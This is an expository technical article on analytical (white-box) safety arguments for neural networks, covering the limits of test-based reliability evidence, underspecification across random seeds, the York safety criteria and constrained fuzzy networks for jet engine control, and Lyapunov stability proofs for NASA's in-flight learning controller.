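# White-Box Analytical Arguments about How Neural Networks Learn and Generalise, for Use in Safety Assurance

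## Why testing is not enough, and what an analytical argument is

A white-box analytical argument derives a claim about a neural network's behaviour from the network's structure, weights or learning rule. Such arguments matter for safety assurance, the branch of engineering that aims to show that an aircraft or a medical device is safe enough to use. Most of the evidence that developers have about neural networks comes from tests, which record what a network did on the inputs that somebody tried. For more than twenty years, researchers have looked for ways to make claims that go beyond those inputs, for systems ranging from small flight controllers to language models.

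A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers until it reaches an output, such as the label "runway". A small network has a few dozen weights, and a language model has hundreds of millions or far more. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. It feeds in examples with known answers, computes a loss (a measure of how far the outputs are from the answers), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, usually with the examples in random order. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, therefore fixes both the starting weights and the order of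 the data.

The training data constrain the network only at the training inputs. Suppose some function $f$ fits $n$ examples exactly, with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that are single numbers. Then for every real number $c$, the function

$$g_c(x) = f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

fits them exactly too, because the added term is zero at each training input. Anywhere else, a suitable $c$ gives $g_c$ any value at all. So infinitely many functions agree on the data and disagree everywhere else. A network of fixed size cannot represent all of them, but when it has many more weights than examples it can usually represent a great many. Generalisation is the name for how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data, and the data alone do not settle it. The structure, the starting weights and the learning rule settle the rest, and these are the raw material of a white-box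 argument.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from the consultancy Adelard, identifies the UK Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) as the first standard to require one explicitly for software. The ministry declared that standard obsolete in 2005 but later decided to bring it back, as *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) recounts. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, summarises the companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, as requiring an argument that a system is safe "for a defined purpose within a defined environment". Because the argument covers only that purpose and environment, a safety case for a network that reads scans from one hospital's machine does not carry over to a different machine.

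In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly describe building such a case by splitting the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into smaller claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. For any dangerous software failure, there are three ways to argue: the failure cannot happen, its probability is acceptably low, or the rest of the system detects and handles it. For example, if the danger is a late output, code analysis might show that the output cannot be late, tests and an analysis of likely inputs might show that it is rarely late, or a watchdog timer might catch it when it is late.

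Kurd and Kelly explain in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that Def Stan 00-55 divides safety arguments into analytical arguments and arguments from testing. An analytical argument derives a claim about behaviour from a description of the system, while a test-based argument infers the claim from a sample of outputs. The terms white-box and black-box instead describe what the analyst looks at. Black-box analysis uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box analysis uses the network's structure, weights or learning rule. All four combinations exist. For example, a tester who picks inputs so that every unit of the network becomes active at least once is doing white-box testing. An engineer who puts a limiter on the network's output, so that no command above ten degrees reaches the rudder, has an analytical argument that treats the network as a black box.

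White-box analysis is routine for ordinary software, whose code fully describes its behaviour. Kurd and Kelly, who later proposed safety criteria for neural networks, pointed out that a typical network's function is spread across its weights in a way that nobody can read. They said that a high-criticality application would need arguments from both analysis and testing, and that earlier work on networks had supplied mostly test results showing high performance.

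### How far a clean test record goes

Suppose a network passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability per trial is $p$, a clean record like that has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

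Ten thousand images without an error thus support the claim that the error rate is at most 0.03% per image. If the network is then used in a vehicle where it processes ten images a second, it handles 36,000 an hour, and the test record is compatible with about eleven errors an hour.

The standard in civil aviation is much stricter, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. If each hour counts as one trial, then by the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is less extravagant than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a thirty-year life. The requirement formally excluded software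 faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA worked through a stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Testing one copy would take 1,141,550 years on average to produce the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years.

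Developers can fix the bugs that testing finds, but reaching the target this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli took a program from an earlier experiment whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to under 0.001 over six bug removals, and extended the trend. On that trend, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so each repair needs another long run without failures before anyone can be confident in it. For a neural network, the usual repair is retraining, which can change every weight at once, so it is unclear how much the hours of testing before retraining could count as evidence afterwards.

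People who cite these numbers sometimes forget their limits. Testing takes less time when a system makes few decisions and each test is quick. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, needs only 16 days of testing. Testing for flight control can't be shortened this way because the system receives ten or more inputs a second. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. They wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt is then about the test harness and the oracle, the part of the set-up that decides whether each output was right. For a network that labels photographs, the oracle is often a person. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours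 at ten images a second would take about $10^{14}$ correctly labelled images.

The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also contains the best account of where an analytical argument could fit. They treat the problem in Bayesian terms, with a prior belief about the failure rate that the test record then updates. For an observer who starts out ignorant and has seen $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further $t$ hours is

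$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after a billion hours without failure, there is an even chance of another billion without failure. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before testing. That belief needs a scientific foundation, which the test record cannot provide but a sound derivation from the system's design might.

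### Equal scores, different networks

This arithmetic assumes that test inputs are statistically like the inputs met in use. That assumption hides a further problem with neural networks, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different networks that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of these networks and compare it to the solutions of a linear system with more unknowns than equations. If the networks in $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently under new conditions, the test score gives no reason to expect that the pipeline has returned one that behaves well under those conditions.

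D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, the usual test set, the copies performed almost identically, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. ImageNet accuracy did not help identify the copies that did better on corrupted images, since every confidence interval for the correlation between the two accuracies included zero. The spread depended on the type of corruption, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. This spread also appeared in much larger networks first trained on 300 million images.

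A more familiar explanation for failures in use is a misleading cue in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they already judge to be cancerous. Any network that fits such data well will tend to share the defect, so testing one network under realistic conditions reveals it in all of them. When the cause is underspecification, the defect depends on the seed. The same team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again identical apart from their random initial values, and compared two of them closely. The two networks' confidence scores were about equally well calibrated on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type absent from that data.

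As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that matters. This is sensible, but it works only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

Newer work extends the finding to small language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. They found that some runs were outliers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) looks at fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. In its most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights was fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, and its harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Some of that difference comes from randomness in how the model generates its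 replies.

Scale seems to solve this problem only partly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-word probabilities of differently seeded models differed during training. The models first converged and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Models also converged faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones, and infrequent inputs tend to be the ones that matter in a safety case.

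### Three forms of claim

Analytical arguments about networks aim at one of three kinds of conclusion. Write $f_w$ for the network with weights $w$.

Under a *worst-case guarantee*, the pair $(x, f_w(x))$ satisfies the specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour, for every input $x$ in a stated set $X$. For example, the network might be guaranteed never to advise a turn towards another aircraft positioned anywhere within a given region. In Weaver and colleagues' scheme, this supports the claim that a failure cannot happen. It does not show that $X$ covers the inputs the system will meet, or that the specification captures what people wanted. For some tasks, nobody can write the specification. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) gives the example of a pedestrian, a concept that has no definition in terms of pixel values. Littlewood and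 Strigini had earlier raised two worries about proofs in general. A proof can contain mistakes, and it concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Eighteen years later they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

An *average-case guarantee* bounds the population risk $R(f_w)$, the expected error over the distribution from which inputs come. It usually has the form

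$$\Pr\big[\,R(f_w) \le \hat{R}(f_w) + \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average error on the training data, $\varepsilon$ bounds the generalisation gap $R - \hat R$, and the probability is over the random draw of those data. Example: with 95% confidence, the network misses the runway in at most 2% of images drawn like the training images. The 3/n rule also yields a claim about average error, but from a test sample; generalisation bounds, the analytical route, compute $\varepsilon$ without one. Nothing in the claim indicates which 2% of images fail, and they could all be night landings. The guarantee also lapses under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use differ from those sampled for training. And a bound can be vacuous: a proof that the error rate is at most 100% is correct and worthless.

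A *learning invariant* is a property that the learning rule cannot break as long as the data stay within stated limits. Let $W$ be a set of weight settings, all of which keep the output in a safe range. If training starts inside $W$, and every permitted update from a point in $W$ leads to a point in $W$, then by induction the weights never leave $W$. For example, an invariant might guarantee that no amount of learning in flight produces a rudder command above ten degrees, as long as sensor readings stay between −1 and 1. The argument does not hold for readings outside those limits. The invariant also does not guarantee that the network learns anything useful, since a network whose weights never change satisfies it.

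### Trained weights and the learning process

An argument about trained weights begins after training has finished. The analyst takes $w$ as given and need not know how training produced it. Underspecification is not a problem, because the argument is about the one member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that goes into the product. However, the result does not apply to retrained weights, so someone has to repeat the analysis after each retraining.

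An argument about the learning process covers every network that the procedure could return from permitted data, so it can remain valid after retraining. A network that keeps learning in use needs this kind of argument, because its weights change after they are analysed. Such an argument is harder to make, because if the procedure can return any member of $\mathcal{F}^*$, a claim about the procedure must hold for the worst member, or the argument must show that the learning rule favours some members over others and by how much. An argument that uses only the architecture, the training data and the test score applies equally to all fifty of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s, including the ones that did worst on pixelated images.

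## The York safety criteria and a network built to be analysed

Between 2003 and 2007, researchers at the University of York tried to get around the problem of unreadable weights by restricting the network. They listed what any safe network would have to do, then looked for a type of network simple enough for engineers to show that it did those things.

Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) report in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* that companies already used neural networks in aerospace and medicine, but only as advisers. Where a mistake could have severe consequences, something or someone else made the final decision. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, permitted networks in critical systems only at the lowest of its four levels of safety integrity. Other researchers had tried to make networks more dependable by training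 several on the same problem, each with different data or a different learning algorithm, and combining their outputs. This made the errors very small, but each network was still a black box. According to Kurd and colleagues, researchers still lacked "white-box analytical arguments" about learning and generalisation.

### What the argument should be about

A process-based argument infers that a system is safe from the way people built it, for example because they followed a coding standard. A product-based argument uses evidence about the system itself. An earlier proposal for certifying neural networks relied heavily on process, with requirements for team management and the use of formal methods in coding. Kurd and colleagues objected that it did not explain how meeting these requirements would make the network's behaviour any safer. For example, a team can prove that its code multiplies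 every input by its assigned weight and adds up the products without error, but the weights can still produce a dangerous command. Kurd and colleagues would accept a process-based argument only if it clearly addressed a specific safety concern.

Product-based arguments need a way to analyse the product, and the York researchers borrowed two terms for this from work on extracting rules from networks. *Pedagogical* analysis works out what a network does from its responses to inputs. If a network opens a valve depending on pressure and temperature, a pedagogical analyst might raise the temperature gradually and record when the valve opens. *Decompositional* analysis works out what each neuron and weight contributes. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly judged that pedagogical analysis could not adequately support the claim that a network computes the right function. Like any test, it covers only the inputs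 that were tried. Decompositional analysis avoids this problem, but it needs a network in which each weight has a meaning that an engineer can state.

### The four criteria

The criteria appear in a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments in which each claim sits in a box above the claims that support it. The top claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting. Four criteria, G2 to G5, support it. The diagram also limits the argument to problems for which conventional software is unsuitable.

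G2 concerns the input-output function that the network computes. In the 2003 version, Kurd and Kelly required that this function be "correctly mapped"; by 2007 the wording was "safely mapped". Both versions allow a network to compute only part of the desired function if engineers have found and dealt with every hazard in that part, and the newer wording suits such a network. This allowance matters because people often turn to neural networks when they cannot write down the complete function. The faults under G2 are internal: a weight with the wrong value, a missing or misplaced connection, a neuron that activates when it should not, or a structure that cannot represent the function at all. These faults can make the network give a hazardous output for a valid input, or make its output jump as the input changes smoothly, which could damage the machinery it controls.

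G3 requires predictable and repeatable behaviour while the network learns. The weights may change, but a safe output must not turn into a hazardous one. If $S(x)$ is the set of safe outputs for an input $x$, and $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, then the central requirement is

$$f_{w_t}(x) \in S(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; f_{w_{t+1}}(x) \in S(x).$$

This is a learning invariant. It depends on G2, because the implication is useless for an input that the network already handles dangerously. Ordinary training does not guarantee the invariant, because adjusting the weights to suit the latest examples can spoil the response to earlier ones. Kurd and colleagues also put some less obvious faults under G3. A network that adds neurons as it learns can run out of memory or take too long to produce its output. The learning algorithm can also fail to learn the required examples in the time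 available.

G4 requires the network to tolerate faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the region it was designed for. The network can either detect and suppress them or respond to them safely. Bad training examples can also corrupt the weights. Kurd and Kelly treated this criterion as optional because in some applications another part of the system guarantees clean inputs.

G5 requires that the network never produce a hazardous output, whatever the input. It covers outputs outside the safe region and missing outputs. G5 is the only criterion for which Kurd and colleagues expected black-box arguments to be useful, because a monitor or limiter on the output can satisfy it.

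The York researchers defended the completeness of these four criteria by matching them against the ways a network can be faulty and the ways those faults can show up. This check is reasonable, but it is only as complete as the list of faults. Because the diagram defines "acceptably safe" by how well a network satisfies the criteria, a hazard that fits none of them would leave the top claim looking fully supported. Kurd and colleagues acknowledged that particular kinds of network might bring new faults, and said that engineers should then add criteria.

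### Putting rules into a network and getting them out

To satisfy G2 and G3 with decompositional analysis, the York researchers used "hybrid" networks, whose structure represents rules. Experts write down what they know as if-then rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. An algorithm converts the rules into a network's neurons, connections and weights. Training on data then refines the network, and a second algorithm converts it back into rules that people can read.

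Suppose a neuron is meant to represent the rule "if the pressure is high and the temperature is high, open the valve". Each input is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false. With a weight of 4 on each input and a threshold of 6, the neuron represents the rule exactly, because both conditions together give 8, which exceeds the threshold, while either alone gives 4. Now suppose that training changes the weights to 7 for pressure and 2 for temperature. High pressure alone gives 7, so the valve opens whatever the temperature. High temperature alone gives 2, so the valve stays shut. An engineer who extracts the rule will read "if the pressure is high, open the valve" and see that training has removed the temperature condition. If that condition was there to stop cold fuel from flooding a chamber, the engineer has found a hazard before anyone runs the system.

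The extraction is exact here because the inputs are 0 or 1 and the neuron has a sharp threshold. Many networks have neurons that respond gradually, and rules extracted from these may only approximate the network's behaviour. A hazard analysis of such rules could miss a hazard that the approximation leaves out. According to Kurd and colleagues, hybrid networks had often generalised better than purely rule-based methods, and rules were easier to extract from them than from conventional networks.

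Kurd and colleagues propose a safety lifecycle that sets out when to do each analysis. They draw it as a W because the work goes from rules down to a network and back up to rules, twice. Most of the safety analysis happens at the top of the W, where engineers can discuss a rule in terms of the real world.

First, experts write the initial rules and engineers look for hazards in them. In response, the engineers may add rules that block specific hazards, or plan extra training data for the most critical rules. The network then goes through *dynamic learning*, in which training may change its structure by adding neurons that represent new rules. Between rounds of training, engineers extract the current rules and check them. If they find a hazard, they can edit the rules by hand or devise new training data that steer the network away from it.

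After dynamic learning, the engineers ask how each rule could change for the worse. For rules like the one about the valve, they consider what would happen if learning added, removed or reversed a condition. For rules containing numbers, they work out how far each number may safely move. They then build these limits into the network. After that, the network may undergo only *static learning*, which adjusts the existing rules within the limits and cannot add neurons or connections, so it can continue after the system enters service.

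Static learning is a compromise between forbidding learning after development and allowing unlimited learning in service. Kurd and Kelly had mentioned the first option in 2003. It keeps the safety argument valid but gives up one of the main reasons for using a network. Unlimited learning would preserve that advantage but invalidate any argument about the weights. With static learning, engineers analyse the whole range of permitted changes in advance. This can limit performance, because the network cannot reach the best setting if it lies outside that range.

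Kurd and colleagues call the resulting basis for certification "partial-but-safe". The engineers claim only that the part of the desired function the network has learned contains no uncontrolled hazards. They do not claim that the rules amount to the whole function, which may be impossible to establish.

### A fuzzy network with limits

The lifecycle still needed a specific network. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) constrains an existing design, the fuzzy self-organising map, to produce the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). SCANN is meant to approximate non-linear functions, such as the best valve position at each engine speed.

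In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "the temperature is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each neuron of a fuzzy self-organising map is a rule, such as "if the temperature is high, output 18". For a given input, every rule applies to some degree, and the network's output is the average of the rules' outputs, weighted by those degrees. Learning adjusts only the numbers in the rules, so engineers can read the rules without the approximate translation that other hybrid networks may need. They derive safety constraints from the hazard analysis and impose them on those numbers.

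The following example is an illustration, much simpler than the published network. Suppose that a controller reads a temperature $x$ between 0 and 100 and has two rules:

- If the temperature is low, output $a_1 = 12$.
- If the temperature is high, output $a_2 = 18$.

Let the degree to which $x$ is low be $\mu_1(x) = 1 - x/100$ and the degree to which it is high be $\mu_2(x) = x/100$. For readings below 0, set $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$; for readings above 100, set $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = 1$. The output is the normalised weighted average

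$$y(x) = \frac{\mu_1(x)\,a_1 + \mu_2(x)\,a_2}{\mu_1(x) + \mu_2(x)}.$$

At 25 degrees, the first rule applies to degree 0.75 and the second to degree 0.25, so the output is $0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 18 = 13.5$.

Suppose hazard analysis has established that the output must stay in the interval $[10, 20]$, and that the engineers therefore keep $a_1$ and $a_2$ in that interval. Define $\lambda_i = \mu_i / (\mu_1 + \mu_2)$. The two $\lambda_i$ are never negative and always add up to 1, so

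$$10 = 10(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2) \;\le\; \lambda_1 a_1 + \lambda_2 a_2 \;\le\; 20(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2) = 20.$$

The middle expression is the output. It stays within the interval for every temperature reading, even if a broken sensor reports a million degrees. This worst-case guarantee has a one-line proof because the output is an average.

The proof depends on dividing by $\mu_1 + \mu_2$ and on at least one rule applying. With other fuzzy sets, an input might count as both low and high to degree 0.9, and without the division the output would be $0.9 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 18 = 27$. Designers often use triangular fuzzy sets, which fall to zero on both sides, so no rule applies to an input beyond the last triangle and the formula becomes 0/0. The network then has no output, which is one of the failures under G5. Engineers therefore have to show that the rules cover every input the controller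 could receive.

Learning can preserve the guarantee too. Suppose that after each example with target $t$, the network moves each $a_i$ in the direction that reduces the squared error and then clips the result to the interval:

$$a_i \leftarrow \min\big(20,\; \max\big(10,\; a_i + \eta\,(t - y)\,\lambda_i\big)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Whatever the target, the new $a_i$ lies between 10 and 20. If the rules start inside the interval, they are still there after any number of updates, and so is the output. The argument does not depend on the training data being sensible, or even on the update reducing the error.

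Suppose that a faulty sensor supplies the target 60 at 25 degrees, and that $\eta = 1$. The error is $60 - 13.5 = 46.5$. Without clipping, $a_1$ would become $12 + 0.75 \times 46.5 \approx 46.9$ and $a_2$ would become $18 + 0.25 \times 46.5 \approx 29.6$, and the next output at 25 degrees would be about 42.6. With clipping, both become 20. The output is now inside its limits, but it is 20 at every temperature, so one bad example has erased the controller's previous response to temperature. If outputs above 16 are dangerous at 25 degrees, the controller has gone from a safe 13.5 to a hazardous 20 without breaking the guarantee.

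Tighter limits on each rule help with this. If $a_1$ must stay in $[10, 14]$ and $a_2$ in $[16, 20]$, then the output at 25 degrees must lie between $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 16 = 11.5$ and $0.75 \times 14 + 0.25 \times 20 = 15.5$, so it can never reach 16. The limits on the output now depend on the temperature and rule out more wrong answers. However, an output of 15.5 where 13.5 would be right may waste fuel or wear out a part, and no limit on the rules can detect that. Someone also has to know in advance that the danger begins at 16.

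The interval also limits how sharply the output can change with temperature. Between 0 and 100 degrees, the slope of $y$ is $(a_2 - a_1)/100$, which is at most 0.1 in magnitude when both outputs lie in $[10, 20]$, so the output cannot jump as the temperature changes smoothly. This holds only between updates. In the faulty-sensor example, a single update moved the output from 13.5 to 20 while the temperature stayed the same. A controller that drives machinery would also need a limit on the size of each update.

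### The jet engine

*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies the network and the lifecycle to a jet engine. The engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and pushes the hot gas out through a nozzle to produce thrust. Its controllers set the fuel flow, the nozzle area, and the angle of the inlet guide vanes, which direct air into the high-pressure compressor.

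The main hazard is surge, in which violent pulsations of air pass through the engine and can cut its thrust or destroy it. Engineers know roughly where surge begins at each engine speed, and they keep the engine a safe distance, called the surge margin, from that point. The best control settings change as the engine wears, so a controller that adapts could perform well for longer than one with a fixed schedule.

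Kurd and Kelly worked through each step of the lifecycle for this application and tested the resulting network on a simulated engine. They reported that the controller could adapt to engine degradation and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. Because these results come from simulation, they are much stronger evidence that the method is practicable than they are for any claim about a real engine. The guarantee that the output stays within its limits does not depend on the simulation, but the claim that those limits prevent surge depends on an accurate understanding of the engine.

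### When the limits are wrong

The York researchers later criticised their own approach on this point. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control* (2009), Kurd, Kelly and colleagues pointed out that the SCANN's limits are fixed before the engine enters service and assume a single set of operating conditions. The limits can become invalid at once in unexpected conditions.

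The paper's example is an aircraft about to collide with something. In normal operation, the objectives for the engine include surge margins of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813°C. To escape a collision, the pilot needs all the thrust the engine can give, so the objectives for that case allow surge margins of 1% and a blade temperature of 1,730°C. Running an engine like this is reckless on an ordinary flight, but it's the safer choice when a collision is seconds away. A controller that kept to its normal limits would satisfy its invariant throughout while holding back the thrust needed to escape.

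Kurd and colleagues' second complaint may be more damaging. They reported that safety engineers cannot practically work out the limits for controllers with several inputs. The number of rules may be one reason. If a controller divides each input into five fuzzy sets and has one rule for every combination, one input needs five rules and six inputs need $5^6 = 15{,}625$, and somebody has to justify the limits for each rule. Fewer rules would reduce the work, but each would cover a larger range of conditions, and a single pair of limits would have to be right for all of them. The controllers also affect one another through the engine, so a safe range for the fuel flow can depend on what the nozzle is doing.

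In response, Kurd and colleagues proposed letting the system revise its limits during operation. Sensors would monitor the engine and its surroundings, and software would estimate the current risks and predict how they would develop. The software would then produce a *safety policy*, a ranked list of objectives. If a collision were imminent, the policy might lower the required surge margin to 0.5%, set maximum thrust as an objective and assign the task to the fuel and guide-vane controllers.

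A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them, would search for fuzzy rules that meet the policy. It would search for the rules of all the controllers together, because solutions found separately could conflict. To save time, it would start from a stored solution for a similar situation. A detailed model of the engine would predict the effects of each candidate, and a "safety discriminator function" would accept or reject it. Smoothing functions would then phase in the new rules gradually, because a nozzle that opens too fast can break. Each policy would expire after a limited time, and the system would then have to plan again.

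The proposal deals with *unexpected* conditions, which Kurd and colleagues distinguish from *unknown* ones. An overheated turbine blade is unexpected because maintenance normally prevents it, but engineers can imagine it and prepare for it. The argument still requires a complete list of hazards in advance.

In the original design, the claim about the output followed from the rules and a line of algebra, but in the new one, the claim that a change of rules is safe depends on sensors, predictions and, above all, the engine model. Kurd and colleagues acknowledged that a flawed model could lead to approval of a plan that makes matters worse, and that even minute changes in the engine could make the model inaccurate. One of their suggestions is to let machine learning keep adjusting the model to the real engine. But then the fixed limits, which were meant to make a learning system safe, depend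 on another learning system, which needs its own safety argument. They wanted the argument for the model to draw on both analysis and tests, and said that much work remained, including on assuring automatically generated policies.

Part of the original guarantee would remain, because Kurd and colleagues would still rely on the constrained network to prevent failures that are unacceptable under any policy, such as a missing output. Proofs that a controller stays stable while it learns address a different part of the problem, which is how learning affects the motion of the controlled machine.

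### What York accepts now

York's current method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It consists of a set of safety case patterns, which are templates for arguments, and a process for producing the evidence while developers build the machine-learning component. Developers do not have to build the component from readable rules, so AMLAS can cover image recognisers with millions of weights, which the methods of 2007 could not.

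AMLAS accepts a correspondingly broader range of evidence. For a pedestrian detector, developers would justify their safety requirements, explain why their data were adequate for the roads where the car will drive, and record why they chose one model over another. They would then test the detector on images not used in development. AMLAS also accepts formal verification, a mathematical proof that the trained network has a stated property, which is the closest it comes to the analytical arguments that Kurd, Kelly and Austin wanted. When nobody can write a specification of the property to be proved, as with detecting every pedestrian, developers have to rely on the test results and their records of how they built the detector.

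## Stability proofs for networks that learn in flight

The limits on York's network keep a controller's output in range, but an aircraft can go out of control even when every command is in range. To rule that out, an argument has to cover how the aircraft moves while the network learns. Control engineers' standard method for this goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used a network that adjusted its weights in flight aboard a modified F-15 fighter, so engineers could compare the stability proof with what happened in the air.

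The aim was to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failure. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aeroplane lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep angle without a matching transfer of fuel. The control system could not handle the resulting change in stability. Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so the network had to work from errors in the aircraft's motion, without information about what had broken.

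### Where the network sits

When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model computes how the aircraft should respond. Dynamic inversion then uses simplified aerodynamics to calculate the control-surface positions that would produce that response. Conventional feedback corrects the difference between the desired and actual motion. These parts make up an ordinary flight controller, which can handle moderate changes in the aircraft. The network adds a further correction for errors too large for the rest of the controller.

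The three networks were small, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Each one multiplied its inputs by its weights and added up the products, 80 times a second. Engineers could therefore interpret every weight. The fourth pitch weight, for example, set how much of a roll command went into the pitch command.

The design follows an architecture that Calise and Rysdyk survey, along with its stability analysis, in *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*. Burken, Hanson and colleagues state in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the tracking error and the network's weights are both guaranteed to remain bounded.

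### The proof in one dimension

A version with one weight shows how the proof works. Let $e$ be the tracking error, the actual pitch rate minus the desired one. The network has one input $f$, called a feature, and one weight $\hat w$, so its correction is $\hat w f$. Suppose that damage adds an unwanted acceleration $-w^* f + d$. The ideal weight $w^*$ would cancel the part that depends on $f$, and $d$ is the approximation error, which no choice of weight can cancel. Write $W = \hat w - w^*$ for the weight error. If the conventional feedback has strength $k$, the tracking error changes at the rate

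$$e' = -ke + Wf + d.$$

Lyapunov's method looks for a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction: it is never negative, and it falls as the system settles. Here, a suitable choice is

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{W^2}{2g},$$

where $g$ is the learning rate. Differentiating and substituting for $e'$ gives

$$V' = -ke^2 + ed + W\left(ef + \frac{W'}{g}\right).$$

The last term is the awkward one, because nobody knows $W$ and it could have either sign. The update law $W' = -g\,e f$ makes the bracket zero. Since $w^*$ is constant, $\hat w$ changes at the same rate as $W$, and the flight computer can apply the law using only $e$ and $f$, both of which it can measure. If $|d|$ never exceeds $D$, what remains is

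$$V' = -ke^2 + ed \;\le\; -|e|\,(k|e| - D).$$

So $V$ falls whenever $|e| > D/k$. With $D = 0.2$ and $k = 2$, the threshold is 0.1.

This does not prove that the error stays below 0.1, because $V$ can rise inside the threshold and nothing in the inequality limits $W$. Suppose that $f$ is stuck at 0.01 while $d$ is 0.2. Given enough time, the weight error settles at $-20$, because $0.01 \times (-20) + 0.2 = 0$, and the tracking error is then zero. If the pilot then does something that raises $f$ to 1, the term $Wf$ jumps from $-0.2$ to $-20$, and the error rises far above 0.1. $V$ falls throughout the excursion, as the proof requires, but only because it had grown so large beforehand. If $f$ shrinks towards zero over time, the weight can drift without limit.

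One remedy is leakage, which constantly pulls the weight towards zero. The update law becomes $\hat w' = -g(ef + \lambda \hat w)$, and a few lines of algebra give

$$V' \le -\frac{k}{2}e^2 - \frac{\lambda}{2}W^2 + \frac{D^2}{2k} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w^*)^2.$$

Now a large weight error also makes $V$ fall, so neither error can grow forever, but the bound is looser. If $|w^*|$ is at most 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, then $V$ falls whenever $e^2 + 0.05W^2 > 0.06$. With $g = 1$, this guarantees only that the error ends up below about 1.1, eleven times the original threshold. Raising $g$ to 10 lowers this bound to about 0.35, so in theory faster learning is safer.

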